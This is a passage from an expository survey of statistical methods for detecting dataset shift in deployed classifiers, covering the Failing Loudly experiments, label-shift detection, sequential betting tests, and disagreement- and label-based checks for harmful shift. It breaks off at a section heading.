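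The test is slow because each reshuffling takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, but estimating the covariances from a small subsample brings the running time close to that of the MMD. In their experiments, Santoro and Panaretos tried 42 combinations of bandwidth and $\gamma$ with a Bonferroni correction, which leaves a level of 0.0012 for each. With 300 reshufflings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, or 0.0033, so the correction cannot guarantee an overall level of 0.05. The false alarm rates they measured were still 0.07 or lower, apart from a single value of 0.10.

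## The Failing Loudly experiments: reduce the data, then test

A shift that affects only a few of many dimensions is hard to detect, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues examined whether reducing each input to fewer dimensions before running a two-sample test helps. The final version came out in 2019, and researchers still use it as a benchmark.

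### From image to alarm

A fixed function first turns each input into a representation, a much shorter list of $K$ numbers. A two-sample test then compares the representations of source inputs with those of target inputs. If a separate test runs on each of the $K$ numbers, the Bonferroni correction combines the results.

Rabanser and colleagues fitted the representations on a training set, then compared the target data with a separate validation set from the source. They used a separate set because a network tends to make more confident predictions on images it was trained on, so a test comparing those images with new ones could indicate a shift even if nothing had changed.

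Shortening the inputs discards information. Many different images share one representation, so the images can shift while the distribution of representations stays the same. No test on the representations can detect such a shift. Rabanser and colleagues speculate that these shifts are "exceedingly unlikely" unless someone constructs them on purpose, and they don't offer the method as a defence against an adversary.

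As a baseline, "Failing Loudly" tested the raw pixel values, 784 for each handwritten digit in MNIST and 3,072 for each photograph in CIFAR-10. Four of the representations reduce an image to 32 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the training images vary most and records each image's position along the first 32, which capture about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. A sparse random projection takes 32 weighted sums of the pixel values, with random weights that are mostly zero. The other two representations come from autoencoders. One autoencoder is trained, and the other keeps its random initial weights, so its 32 numbers are random nonlinear functions of the image.

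The other representations come from classifiers. The label classifier is a ResNet-18 network trained on source data, and it assigns a probability to each of the ten classes. Its soft outputs are all ten probabilities, and its hard output is the most probable class. The domain classifier, like those in the classifier tests above, is trained on half of each sample to distinguish source data from target data.

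For each representation made up of several numbers, Rabanser and colleagues tried both a separate KS test on each number and a single MMD permutation test. They used a chi-squared test for the hard outputs and a binomial test for the domain classifier's accuracy.

### Why a classifier's predictions reveal label shift

The idea of testing a classifier's outputs comes from Lipton and colleagues, who derived it for label shift. They call it black-box shift detection because it needs no access to the classifier's inner workings.

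Let $\hat y$ be the class that a fixed classifier predicts. The prediction depends on the true label only through the input. Under label shift, inputs from class $j$ have the same distribution in source and target, so the classifier also makes the same mix of predictions for them:

$$q(\hat y=i \mid y=j) = p(\hat y=i \mid y=j) = C_{ij}.$$

The numbers $C_{ij}$ form a confusion matrix, in which column $j$ shows how often the classifier gives each answer when the true class is $j$. Summing over the true classes gives the overall frequency of each prediction, $p(\hat y=i)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,p(y=j)$ for the source and $q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,q(y=j)$ for the target. Subtracting one from the other gives

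$$q(\hat y=i)-p(\hat y=i)=\sum_j C_{ij}\,\bigl[q(y=j)-p(y=j)\bigr].$$

The change in predicted-class frequencies is therefore the confusion matrix times the change in true-class frequencies. If the true frequencies stay the same, so do the predicted ones. If the matrix is invertible, multiplying by its inverse recovers the change in true frequencies from the change in predicted ones, so a test on predictions can detect any label shift, given enough data. Lipton and colleagues also require that every class in the target appear in the source.

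Suppose a pneumonia classifier gives a positive result for 80% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 10% to 30%, the share of positive results rises from 17% to 31%. With two classes, the change in the share of positive results equals the change in the disease rate multiplied by the difference between the positive rates for patients with and without the disease, here $0.8-0.1=0.7$. Dividing the observed rise of 14 points by 0.7 gives the true rise of 20 points.

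The classifier does not have to be accurate, because the method fails completely only if positive results are equally common among sick and healthy patients. But a poor classifier weakens the signal. If it gave a positive result for 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, the same outbreak would raise the share of positive results by only 2 points, and detecting that change would take far more data.

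With more than two classes, the matrix is invertible if no column is a weighted combination of the others. If a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it, the matrix has a row of zeros and no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest using soft outputs in that case, because the classifier may still assign the rare class a higher probability for its true members.

One experiment tested the method on MNIST by removing some of the fives from the source data. When there was no shift, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. When half the fives were missing, a KS test on the classifier's outputs had more power than a fast kernel test on the images, and nearly as much power as a test that used the true labels.

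### When the shift is not label shift

Suppose the disease rate stays at 10%, but a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudier and raises the share of healthy patients with a positive result from 10% to about 26%. Positive results again rise from 17% to 31%. An alarm would be correct, because the X-rays have changed, but dividing by 0.7 would wrongly suggest an outbreak.

The alarm remains valid whatever the kind of shift. If source and target inputs have the same distribution, any fixed function of them, including a classifier's predictions, also has the same distribution in both. A change in the distribution of predictions therefore means that the inputs have changed, and the usual limit on false alarms holds. The argument that a shift will also change the predictions does need label shift. If the new scanner hid some true cases and produced an equal number of false ones, the share of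 positive results would stay the same and a test on hard outputs would detect nothing.

Lipton and colleagues propose a way to check the label-shift assumption. They estimate how much more or less common each class has become, weight the source examples to match, and measure the MMD between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs. Under label shift, this distance should be no larger than sampling error would explain. In the example of the cloudy scans, the weighted source data would contain more pneumonia but no cloudy scans of healthy lungs, so the distance would stay large.

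### The experiments

Rabanser and colleagues split MNIST into 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-10 into 40,000, 10,000 and 10,000. They then altered the test images in ten ways:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255);
- small, medium or large combinations of rotation, translation and zoom;
- adversarial changes, which are slight changes to the pixels calculated to make a classifier err;
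- "knock-out", which removes images of one class;
- medium image changes combined with knock-out;
- medium image changes in a test set that contains only one class.

The shifts altered or removed 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Target samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, although the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because they required too much computation. Every test ran at an overall significance level of 0.05, on five random splits of the validation and test data.

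The table shows how often each method reported a shift, averaged over all the shifts and both datasets.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Principal components, KS | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Random projection, KS | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Trained autoencoder, KS | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
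| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Soft outputs, KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Hard outputs, chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier, binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| Trained autoencoder, MMD | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Soft outputs, MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |

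Soft outputs with KS tests did best overall, detecting 19% of shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. This is convenient because anyone who has deployed a classifier already has these outputs. Hard outputs needed about ten times as many images to do as well, so the probabilities contain a lot of information that the predicted class alone does not.

The choice of test mattered as much as the representation. With 1,000 images, KS tests on soft outputs detected 70% of shifts, while the MMD detected only 50%. This is probably because a good classifier gives most images a probability close to 0 or 1. A fall in confidence from 99.9% to 99% is too small a distance to affect the MMD much, but it can change the order of the values, which is all the KS test uses.

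Training the autoencoder helped little. With the MMD, the untrained network did at least as well as the trained one at every sample size, perhaps because a network that learns to reconstruct clean images also learns to discard noise. The domain classifier performed poorly with small samples, since 10 target images leave only five for training.

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests with the strict Bonferroni correction did about as well as the MMD overall. This result may not hold for other data. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) found that separate KS tests had lower power in most of its experiments, which changed the mix of patients or images.

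### Which shifts stayed hidden

An average detection rate of 70% depends heavily on which shifts the experimenters chose. The next table breaks the rate down by shift, using the best representation for each kind of test.

| Shift | Soft outputs, KS: 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | Untrained autoencoder, MMD: 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
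| Large noise | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small image change | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Medium image change | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Large image change | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Medium image change and knock-out | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One class only, medium image change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

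Each rate comes from only 30 trials (two datasets, three fractions and five splits), so small differences mean little. The rate of 0.10 for small noise is three alarms in 30. If there were no shift, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still raise three or more alarms in 30 independent trials about 19% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the method detected small noise, even with 10,000 images.

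Knock-out is a pure label shift, the case for which Lipton and colleagues designed the method, yet it was among the hardest shifts to detect because small removals barely change the class proportions. With ten equal classes, removing a tenth of the zeros lowers their share from 10% to 9.1%. For a near-perfect classifier, this produces a KS gap of less than 0.01 in the output for that class, but with 10,000 images on each side, a test on one of ten outputs needs a gap of about 0.024. Removing half the zeros gives a gap of 0.047 and removing all of them gives 0.10, so the test should detect these two cases and miss the first, which fits the observed rate of 70%.

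Adversarial changes were much easier to detect from soft outputs than from the autoencoder, plausibly because they barely alter the image but are designed to change the classifier's answer. Shifts were also easier to detect when they affected more of the images. With 1,000 images, KS tests on soft outputs detected 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the data and 84% of those that affected all of it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for finding individual outliers may be better when only a few images have changed. The reviewers accepted the paper, but their main objection was that it did not compare two-sample tests with other kinds of method.

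### A later test on medical images

How well soft outputs detect a shift depends on whether the shift affects the classifier's task. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. When they changed how common the disease was, KS tests on soft outputs did better than any MMD test on image features. When the researchers changed the proportion of women among the chest X-ray patients, soft outputs detected fewer than 5% of the shifts. In mammograms from 250 examinations, soft outputs detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

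A network trained to recognize pneumonia has little reason to preserve a patient's sex in its output, so a test on that output can miss a change in the proportion of women. This is a natural example of the lost information that Rabanser and colleagues thought would rarely matter. Tests worked best on features from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. With 250 chest X-rays, tests on these features detected an average of 85% of the changes in the proportion of women, and with 1,000 they detected all of them.

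Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both tests and applying a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values together. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every kind of shift they tried more than 80% of the time. They also adjusted the source data to match the target's estimated disease rate and tested again, much as Lipton and colleagues had proposed. If the difference in image features disappeared, they attributed the shift to the disease rate alone. With 1,000 images, they identified such shifts correctly 95% of the time.

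### The no-shift control and MNIST's own split

Detection rates mean little if a test also raises alarms when nothing has changed, so Rabanser and colleagues included controls with no shift. In one, they shuffled COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects taken from all angles, and divided it at random. The tests correctly detected no shift. When the researchers instead put angles from 0° to 175° in the source and the rest in the target, the tests detected one. They also plotted p-values for random splits of other datasets, but they did not publish a table of false alarm rates, and five splits are too few to check a rate of 5%. Roschewitz and colleagues repeated their own control 200 times and found rates near 5% on most datasets. The exception was the mammograms, where tests on soft outputs raised somewhat too many alarms, which they attribute to the very unequal class sizes. Another possible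 cause is that each examination contributed four images, which a KS test treats as independent.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers had long treated as samples from one distribution. The tests detected a shift. Many of the images that the domain classifier assigned most confidently to the test set were sixes. On average, sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$, far below the corrected threshold of $6.3\times10^{-5}$.

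The likely explanation is that different people wrote the two sets. Wagstaff (2025) explains in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* that the creators of MNIST made sure no writer had digits in both. This was a sensible way to measure how well a classifier reads unfamiliar handwriting. But Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the images to their writers in *Cold Case* and found that 48 employees of the US Census Bureau had written half of the 10,000 test digits. Each contributed about a hundred digits, including around ten sixes.

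If one person's sixes all lean the same way, ten of them provide little more evidence than one, yet the KS test counts them as ten independent observations. The tiny p-value is strong evidence that the digits are not i.i.d., as Rabanser and colleagues conclude, but weaker evidence that the two groups of writers come from different populations. A permutation test that moved each writer's digits together would be a better way to test for a difference between the populations. The main experiments avoid the problem because their random splits put digits by the same writer on both sides.

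### A 2026 reproduction

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced three of the study's methods: KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and the kernel MMD test. Averaged over sample sizes, their detection rates differed from the originals by 0.030 to 0.053, depending on the method. The largest gaps were for random projections, where their rate was 0.14 lower at both 10 and 1,000 images. They did not repeat the tests on classifier outputs, so their work supports the baseline figures but does not test the main finding that soft outputs do best.

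They also reported results for the two datasets separately, which the original tables did not do. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined image and label shift on MNIST but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. Without a classifier, both kinds of KS test detected none of the adversarial changes to CIFAR-10, and the MMD detected 7%.

### 137.5 million rows

Pullu and colleagues work with Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and wanted to know whether the tests still work on industrial data. They used a table of 137.5 million rows from the company's recommendation system. Of the table's 158 ordinary numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros. They kept the other ten and added an artificial label.

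At first, the label was positive if a collection of products had any visual similarity to a reference product, which was true of 22% of rows. Partway through the data, a rule based on text similarity began to replace this one, and it was true of 45% of rows. The inputs stayed the same and only $p(y \mid x)$ changed, but the tests could detect this because they also received the label column.

They divided the table into 50 consecutive blocks of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample. The new rule could change the labels of up to about 26% of the rows in a block in the strong version, and about 1.4% in the weak version.

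An MMD test with 200 random Fourier features worked well on the strong drift. On average it flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks and 3.2% of the unaffected ones, in under three seconds per block. Its statistic rose and fell with the amount of drift, with a correlation of 0.94. The false alarm figure came from a single unaffected block in each run, and the products in that block did differ, with collections 19% larger than average. On the weak drift, the test flagged none of the affected blocks.

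The KS tests on separate columns flagged every block, whether or not the label had changed, and their statistic was almost unrelated to the amount of drift. Two columns of identification numbers caused this, one for products, with about 5.9 million distinct values, and one for owners, with about 183,000. In these columns, the gap between the reference sample and every block was about 0.20, while the real change in the label column produced a gap of only about 0.06. The combined test reports the largest gap, so its result reflected the identifiers rather than the label.

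The gap was so large because Pullu and colleagues took the first 10,000 rows of the reference table and the first 20,000 rows of each block instead of drawing rows at random. Rows stored near each other may share owners or products, so the first rows may not represent the rest. At these sample sizes, a gap above about 0.021 in any of the 11 columns is significant, and a gap of 0.20 is nearly ten times that. The KS test correctly detected that the two samples differed, but the difference had nothing to do with the drift.

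Pullu and colleagues did not determine whether the sampling or the very large number of distinct values was to blame. In theory, the sampling is the more likely cause, because two random samples from the same distribution would rarely differ significantly, however many distinct values a column has. The team recommends either drawing both samples the same way or removing the identifiers, but has not yet tested either remedy.

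The result also does not show that kernel tests are generally better than KS tests at this scale. The exact MMD, run on 3,000 rows at a time, flagged 98% of the unaffected blocks, and its statistic did not follow the drift either. The random-feature version had two advantages. It used every row of each block, and Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using blocks from before the drift began, so that ordinary differences between the reference and later data did not set off an alarm.

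## Monitoring a deployed model: repeated tests and harmful shifts

The tests described so far compare two fixed samples once. A deployed model keeps receiving data, and its operators may want to test every day or after every input. Each extra test is another chance for a false alarm, and even a correct alarm does not show whether the model's predictions have become worse.

### False alarms from repeated tests

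If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at level 0.05 have a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of raising at least one false alarm. A team that tests a fresh batch every working day can expect a false alarm about once a month.

The same thing happens if the team keeps adding data to one sample and testing again. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a stream of zeros and ones with a mean of 0.6. They computed a standard lower confidence bound on the mean, which should exceed the true value 10% of the time. The error rate was close to 10% at any sample size fixed in advance. But when they recomputed the bound as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

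A Bonferroni correction can control false alarms across repeated tests by dividing the total allowed error rate among them. If testing continues indefinitely, the significance levels must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. For example, test $i$ can use level $0.05 \times 6/(\pi^2 i^2)$, which adds up to 0.05 over all tests. By the thirtieth test the level is about 0.00003, so only a very large shift would be significant.

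Many monitoring systems compare a reference sample with a sliding window of the latest inputs. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that consecutive tests then use almost the same data, so if one statistic is below the threshold, the next probably is too. In their experiments, the actual false alarm rate was orders of magnitude below the nominal limit. As a result, operators don't know their false alarm rate, and the detector is less sensitive than it could be.

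### Testing by betting

A sequential test limits the false alarm rate over the whole run, however long it lasts. One way to construct such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1, can never go into debt, and bets against the null hypothesis of no shift each time a data point arrives. The odds are fair if the null hypothesis is true, so the gambler's wealth cannot grow on average. Good bets make it grow quickly if the data have shifted, and the test reports a shift when it reaches 20.

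To see why this limits false alarms to 5%, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and that this happens with probability $P$ under the null hypothesis. These successes alone contribute $20P$ to the gambler's expected wealth, which is at most 1, so $P$ is at most 0.05. In general, if $W_n$ is the wealth after $n$ bets, then under the null hypothesis

$$P(\text{there is some } n \text{ with } W_n \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

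This result is Ville's inequality. It holds for any number of bets, so the operators can check the test as often as they like. A process like $W_n$, whose expected next value equals its current value, is called a martingale.

This guarantee can make detection slow. During a long quiet period, losing bets can reduce the gambler's wealth to 0.01, and it must then grow 2,000-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 20. One remedy is to start a new gambler at every time step and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the average time to a false alarm is then at least $1/\alpha$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the guaranteed average is only 20 steps, so an operator who wants 10,000 has to set $\alpha$ to 0.0001.

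### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets on how unusual each new data point is. A function scores how normal each point looks, and the newest point's p-value is roughly the share of all points so far that look at least as unusual. If the points are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. A simple bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which averages 1 for uniform p-values. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71, so a run of unusual points soon raises wealth enough to trigger an alarm.

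The method assumes only that the data are exchangeable when nothing has changed. But it compares new points with earlier points in the same stream, so it can miss a shift that was there from the start. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with two overlapping classes, where raising the share of positive examples from 25% to 75% increases the classifier's error rate from about 13% to 26%. When all the data came from the shifted distribution, wealth did not grow, because the shifted points are exchangeable with one another. Putting 100 source points first helped, but the method still detected the shift in only a small fraction of the 50 runs.

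The martingales reliably detected only sharp drifts. They behaved much the same in a slow drift that harmed accuracy and in one that did not, even though their scores used the true labels. In 2025, Prinster and colleagues published a variant that weights the data to allow for covariate shift. According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), it both detects change points and adapts to this shift as data arrive.

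### Betting on a classifier's guesses

A score that reduces each input to one number works poorly for images. *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses classifier tests instead. These tests suit a stream of inputs because the classifier can predict each new input's origin before training on it. Every input then serves as both test and training data, so there is no need to hold out half the sample for testing. The paper assumes covariate shift, which affects how to interpret an alarm, but the null hypothesis concerns only the inputs.

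*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar test for robots. Each data point is a whole episode, such as one aircraft taxiing down a runway, so the test does not count dependent moments within an episode as separate evidence. A neural network receives one old and one new episode in random order and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, any network will be right half the time. The new episode then joins the training data, so the network can learn about changes that began after deployment.

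If $S_n$ of the first $n$ predictions are correct, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e\right)^n}.$$

A correct prediction multiplies wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, which averages 1. Luo and colleagues raise an alarm when wealth reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole run. Thirteen correct predictions in a row reach that level, while a network that is right 75% of the time needs about 35 episodes. If the network is right less than 62% of the time, wealth tends to shrink, because the formula stakes 46% of it on every prediction. A smaller stake can detect weaker shifts, but slowly. With a stake of 20%, a network with 60% accuracy would need about 230 episodes.

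The test assumes that old and new episodes are exchangeable when nothing has changed. For the bets to be fair, each prediction must also compare the new episode with an old one that hasn't been used before. Suppose the same old episode were used every time, and the network always chose the brighter of the two as the newer. If the old episode happened to be unusually dark, the network would usually be right even without a shift. When nothing has changed, the chance of 13 correct answers in a row would be 1 in 14, compared with 1 in 8,192 for independent guesses.

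In a flight simulator and on a laboratory robot built to mimic a free-flying spacecraft, the method detected gradually worsening conditions up to 11 times faster than a baseline. In every experiment that ended in failure, it raised an alarm before the failure. Luo and colleagues say it is useful mainly for gradual changes across repeated episodes. It cannot warn of a sudden event within an episode, because each episode is only one bet. Later work also applies sequential tests to a reinforcement learning agent's rewards.

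### Significant differences can be small

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated testing, but they still test whether two distributions are exactly the same. With enough data, trivial differences become statistically significant. In a KS test with a million inputs in each sample, a gap of 0.002 is significant at the 0.05 level.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, measured the size of real shifts in road tests of self-driving cars. They kept the driving system the same so that differences would mainly reflect roads and traffic. They used a network to reduce each recorded scenario to 64 numbers and a classifier to tell two sets of scenarios apart. The classifier's accuracy was 53.3% when the sets came from different weeks in the same region and 66.5% when they came from different regions in the same week.

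Their typical test used about 20,000 held-out scenarios. With that many, even 53.3% accuracy is about nine standard errors above chance. The p-values for both differences would therefore be extremely small, but the accuracies show that the difference between regions is much larger than the one between weeks. Doubling the excess over 50% gives a lower limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. This limit is about 0.07 between weeks and 0.33 between regions. In permutation tests, the number of reshufflings also limits how small the p-value can be. On synthetic data, Lu and colleagues got the same p-value of 0.012 for a slight shift (53.1% accuracy) and a large one (64.9%).

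The classifier also helped locate the differences between weeks, which included more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary changes to the road. Lu and colleagues reweighted scenarios from one week to match two later weeks, then used them to estimate how often uncomfortable driving occurred. The estimates had relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50%. Reweighting works if the earlier data include every kind of scenario met later, and if each kind is as likely to cause discomfort as before.

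### Large differences can be harmless

Even a large shift may not reduce a model's accuracy. The change of viewing angle that Rabanser and colleagues detected in COIL-100 did not reduce their classifier's accuracy. Ginsberg (2023) gives a simpler example in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*. Blacking out the corners of MNIST images changes every affected image in the same way, but a small network still classifies nearly all of them correctly, probably because the digits are in the middle.

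A harmful shift can also be hard to see in individual variables. Ginsberg trained a classifier to detect heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The nine input variables look similar in the two groups when plotted one at a time, but the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than random guessing.

The harm also depends on the model. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to classify aerial scenes from the RESISC45 dataset, then tested them on matching classes from two other datasets, AID and UCMerced.

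| Network | Accuracy: RESISC45 → AID | Accuracy: RESISC45 → UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

ResNet-18 lost about 14 points in the shift to UCMerced, and ViT-B/16 lost about 7. A two-sample test on the raw images would give the same result for both networks.

Almansour and Tonguz also tried three open-source monitoring tools on the networks' internal features. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew. The Cramér-von Mises test did well even with 16 images. It adds up the squared gaps between two distribution functions, whereas the KS test takes the largest gap. Scoring a single image took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds, but the scores separated the two collections only moderately, with an AUROC between 0.71 and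 0.77 for ResNet-18 on UCMerced. The detection rates for windows cover only shifted data, so they do not measure false alarms.

### What inputs alone cannot establish

Even a better statistical test cannot reliably tell whether a shift is harmful if it uses only the model's inputs. Suppose a hospital's model receives a new batch of patient records. Its diagnoses may be as accurate as ever, or a new treatment may have changed how the disease develops and made many of them wrong. If the records are identical in both cases, any test that uses only the records is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. A test with at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm when accuracy has not fallen therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting a fall.

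Without labels or assumptions about how labels depend on inputs, no test can show that accuracy has fallen, whether or not the inputs have changed. Every method for detecting harmful shifts therefore needs further information, such as a list of acceptable changes, an assumption about the model or a supply of labels.

### Deciding which changes to allow

The simplest extra information is a tolerance, $\epsilon$. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) test the null hypothesis that the distance between source and target is at most $\epsilon$. The usual permutation test no longer works because the two distributions may differ even when this null hypothesis is true, so their points may not be interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues instead rely on their distance estimate being approximately normal in large samples, which requires i.i.d.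 data.

They measure distance with a rescaled MMD. With a Gaussian kernel, they divide the squared MMD by 4 minus the average similarity within each distribution, because pairs of distributions with the same MMD can be easy or hard to tell apart, depending on how concentrated they are. An operator can set $\epsilon$ to the distance between two datasets on which the model is known to perform acceptably. This works only if a larger distance usually means a larger loss of accuracy, and the heart disease and MNIST examples show that a small difference can do more harm than a conspicuous one.

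A test of no adverse shift also changes the null hypothesis. Its null is that the new sample is no worse than the old one, and it compares them using a score for which higher means worse, such as the model's uncertainty. The statistic gives most weight to high scores, so changes among easy inputs matter little. The operator has to supply a score that reflects harm, and the choice affects the result. Where two classes overlap, for example, inputs can be very common but still hard to classify. An uncertainty score could detect an increase in such inputs, which a rarity score would miss. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that one such test works on a single fixed sample, so using it continuously would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

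Some changes are expected. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a model that classifies photographs of animals taken by day and night. Every night batch differs from the full training set, so an ordinary test would raise an alarm every night. The paper's test requires a context variable for each input, here the time of day, and compares only inputs with similar contexts. It would therefore accept a night batch containing only wolves and owls but flag owls in a daytime batch.

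Ordinary reshuffling would break the link between an input's context and the sample it belongs to. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore estimate the probability that an input with a given context belongs to the new data, and use it to reassign the input at random. If 90% of all night images are new, each night image has a 90% chance of being labelled new in every reshuffling. The reference data must include the contexts that occur in use, and the operator must choose the context variables well. If someone made camera temperature a context variable, the test could miss images spoiled by an overheating camera.

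### Disagreement between models

The Detectron, which Ginsberg describes in his thesis, uses the training data to test whether a shift might be harmful. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the original data but disagree with it on the new inputs. If the classifiers can easily do both, the training data do not determine the right answers for the new inputs, so the deployed model's answers there are less trustworthy.

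A flexible classifier can learn to disagree about some familiar inputs too, so the Detectron needs a baseline. In one experiment, Ginsberg ran the procedure 100 times on unseen samples of 50 CIFAR-10 images and set the threshold so that only 5% of these runs exceeded it. The Detectron then detected the shift in 83% of samples of 50 images from CIFAR-10.1. The likelihood-ratio test of Santoro and Panaretos had about the same power with 1,000 images from each dataset. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Detectron also uses a trained model and its labelled training set.

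The result depends on the type of classifier used. In a simple example with a curved boundary between two classes, straight-line classifiers could not disagree even about distant points, while very flexible curves could disagree about points close to the training data. Training for too long has a similar effect, because a large network eventually disagrees about both old and new data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), which introduced the Detectron, reports that the method does especially well with as few as ten new examples. The method assumes covariate shift, so it does not detect changes in the relation between input and label. Disagreement is evidence only of possible harm, because the deployed model may be right where other classifiers could disagree with it.

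The Detectron has to train new classifiers for every sample it tests. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, another method based on disagreement, which does not need the training data during monitoring. D3M is designed to ignore shifts that do not reduce performance. The paper proves that D3M can detect harmful shifts from a finite sample, but only under assumptions about how the distribution changes.

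### Using a few labels well

Labels provide direct evidence of harm, and a few can be enough. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a domain classifier to choose the new inputs that look least like the source. A person labels these, and the operator checks how often the deployed model gets them right. In their experiments, this approximated accuracy on the target well, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images. It correctly classed the COIL-100 shift as harmless and a medium distortion of MNIST digits as harmful.

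But the chosen inputs are not typical. If only 1% of the new data are strange, accuracy on the strangest examples may be very low while overall accuracy is fine. The check can also miss errors on inputs that look familiar. Labeling a random sample avoids both problems. With 100 labels and a true accuracy of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

With more labels, one can tell what kind of shift has occurred. The DetectShift software by Maia Polo and colleagues splits a shift into parts, using their identity above, and tests each part separately. To test whether the inputs within each class have changed, it shuffles which examples are marked as source or target, but only among examples with the same label. Testing whether the relation of label to input has changed is harder, because few examples have exactly the same input. For this test, DetectShift draws new labels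 from an estimated model of $p(y \mid x)$, so the limit on false alarms is only as reliable as that model. The test for a change in the inputs needs no labels, but the others require labelled samples from both source and target.

Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a smaller group. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. If a tenth of the patients accounted for the whole difference, accuracy for them would have fallen by 20 points. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount in any subgroup above a chosen size. It tests separately for losses due to changes in the inputs and losses due to changes in the relation between inputs and labels, then looks for variables that could explain them. It needs labels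 from both hospitals, and experts have to set the minimum subgroup size and performance loss before testing.

### Tracking errors over time

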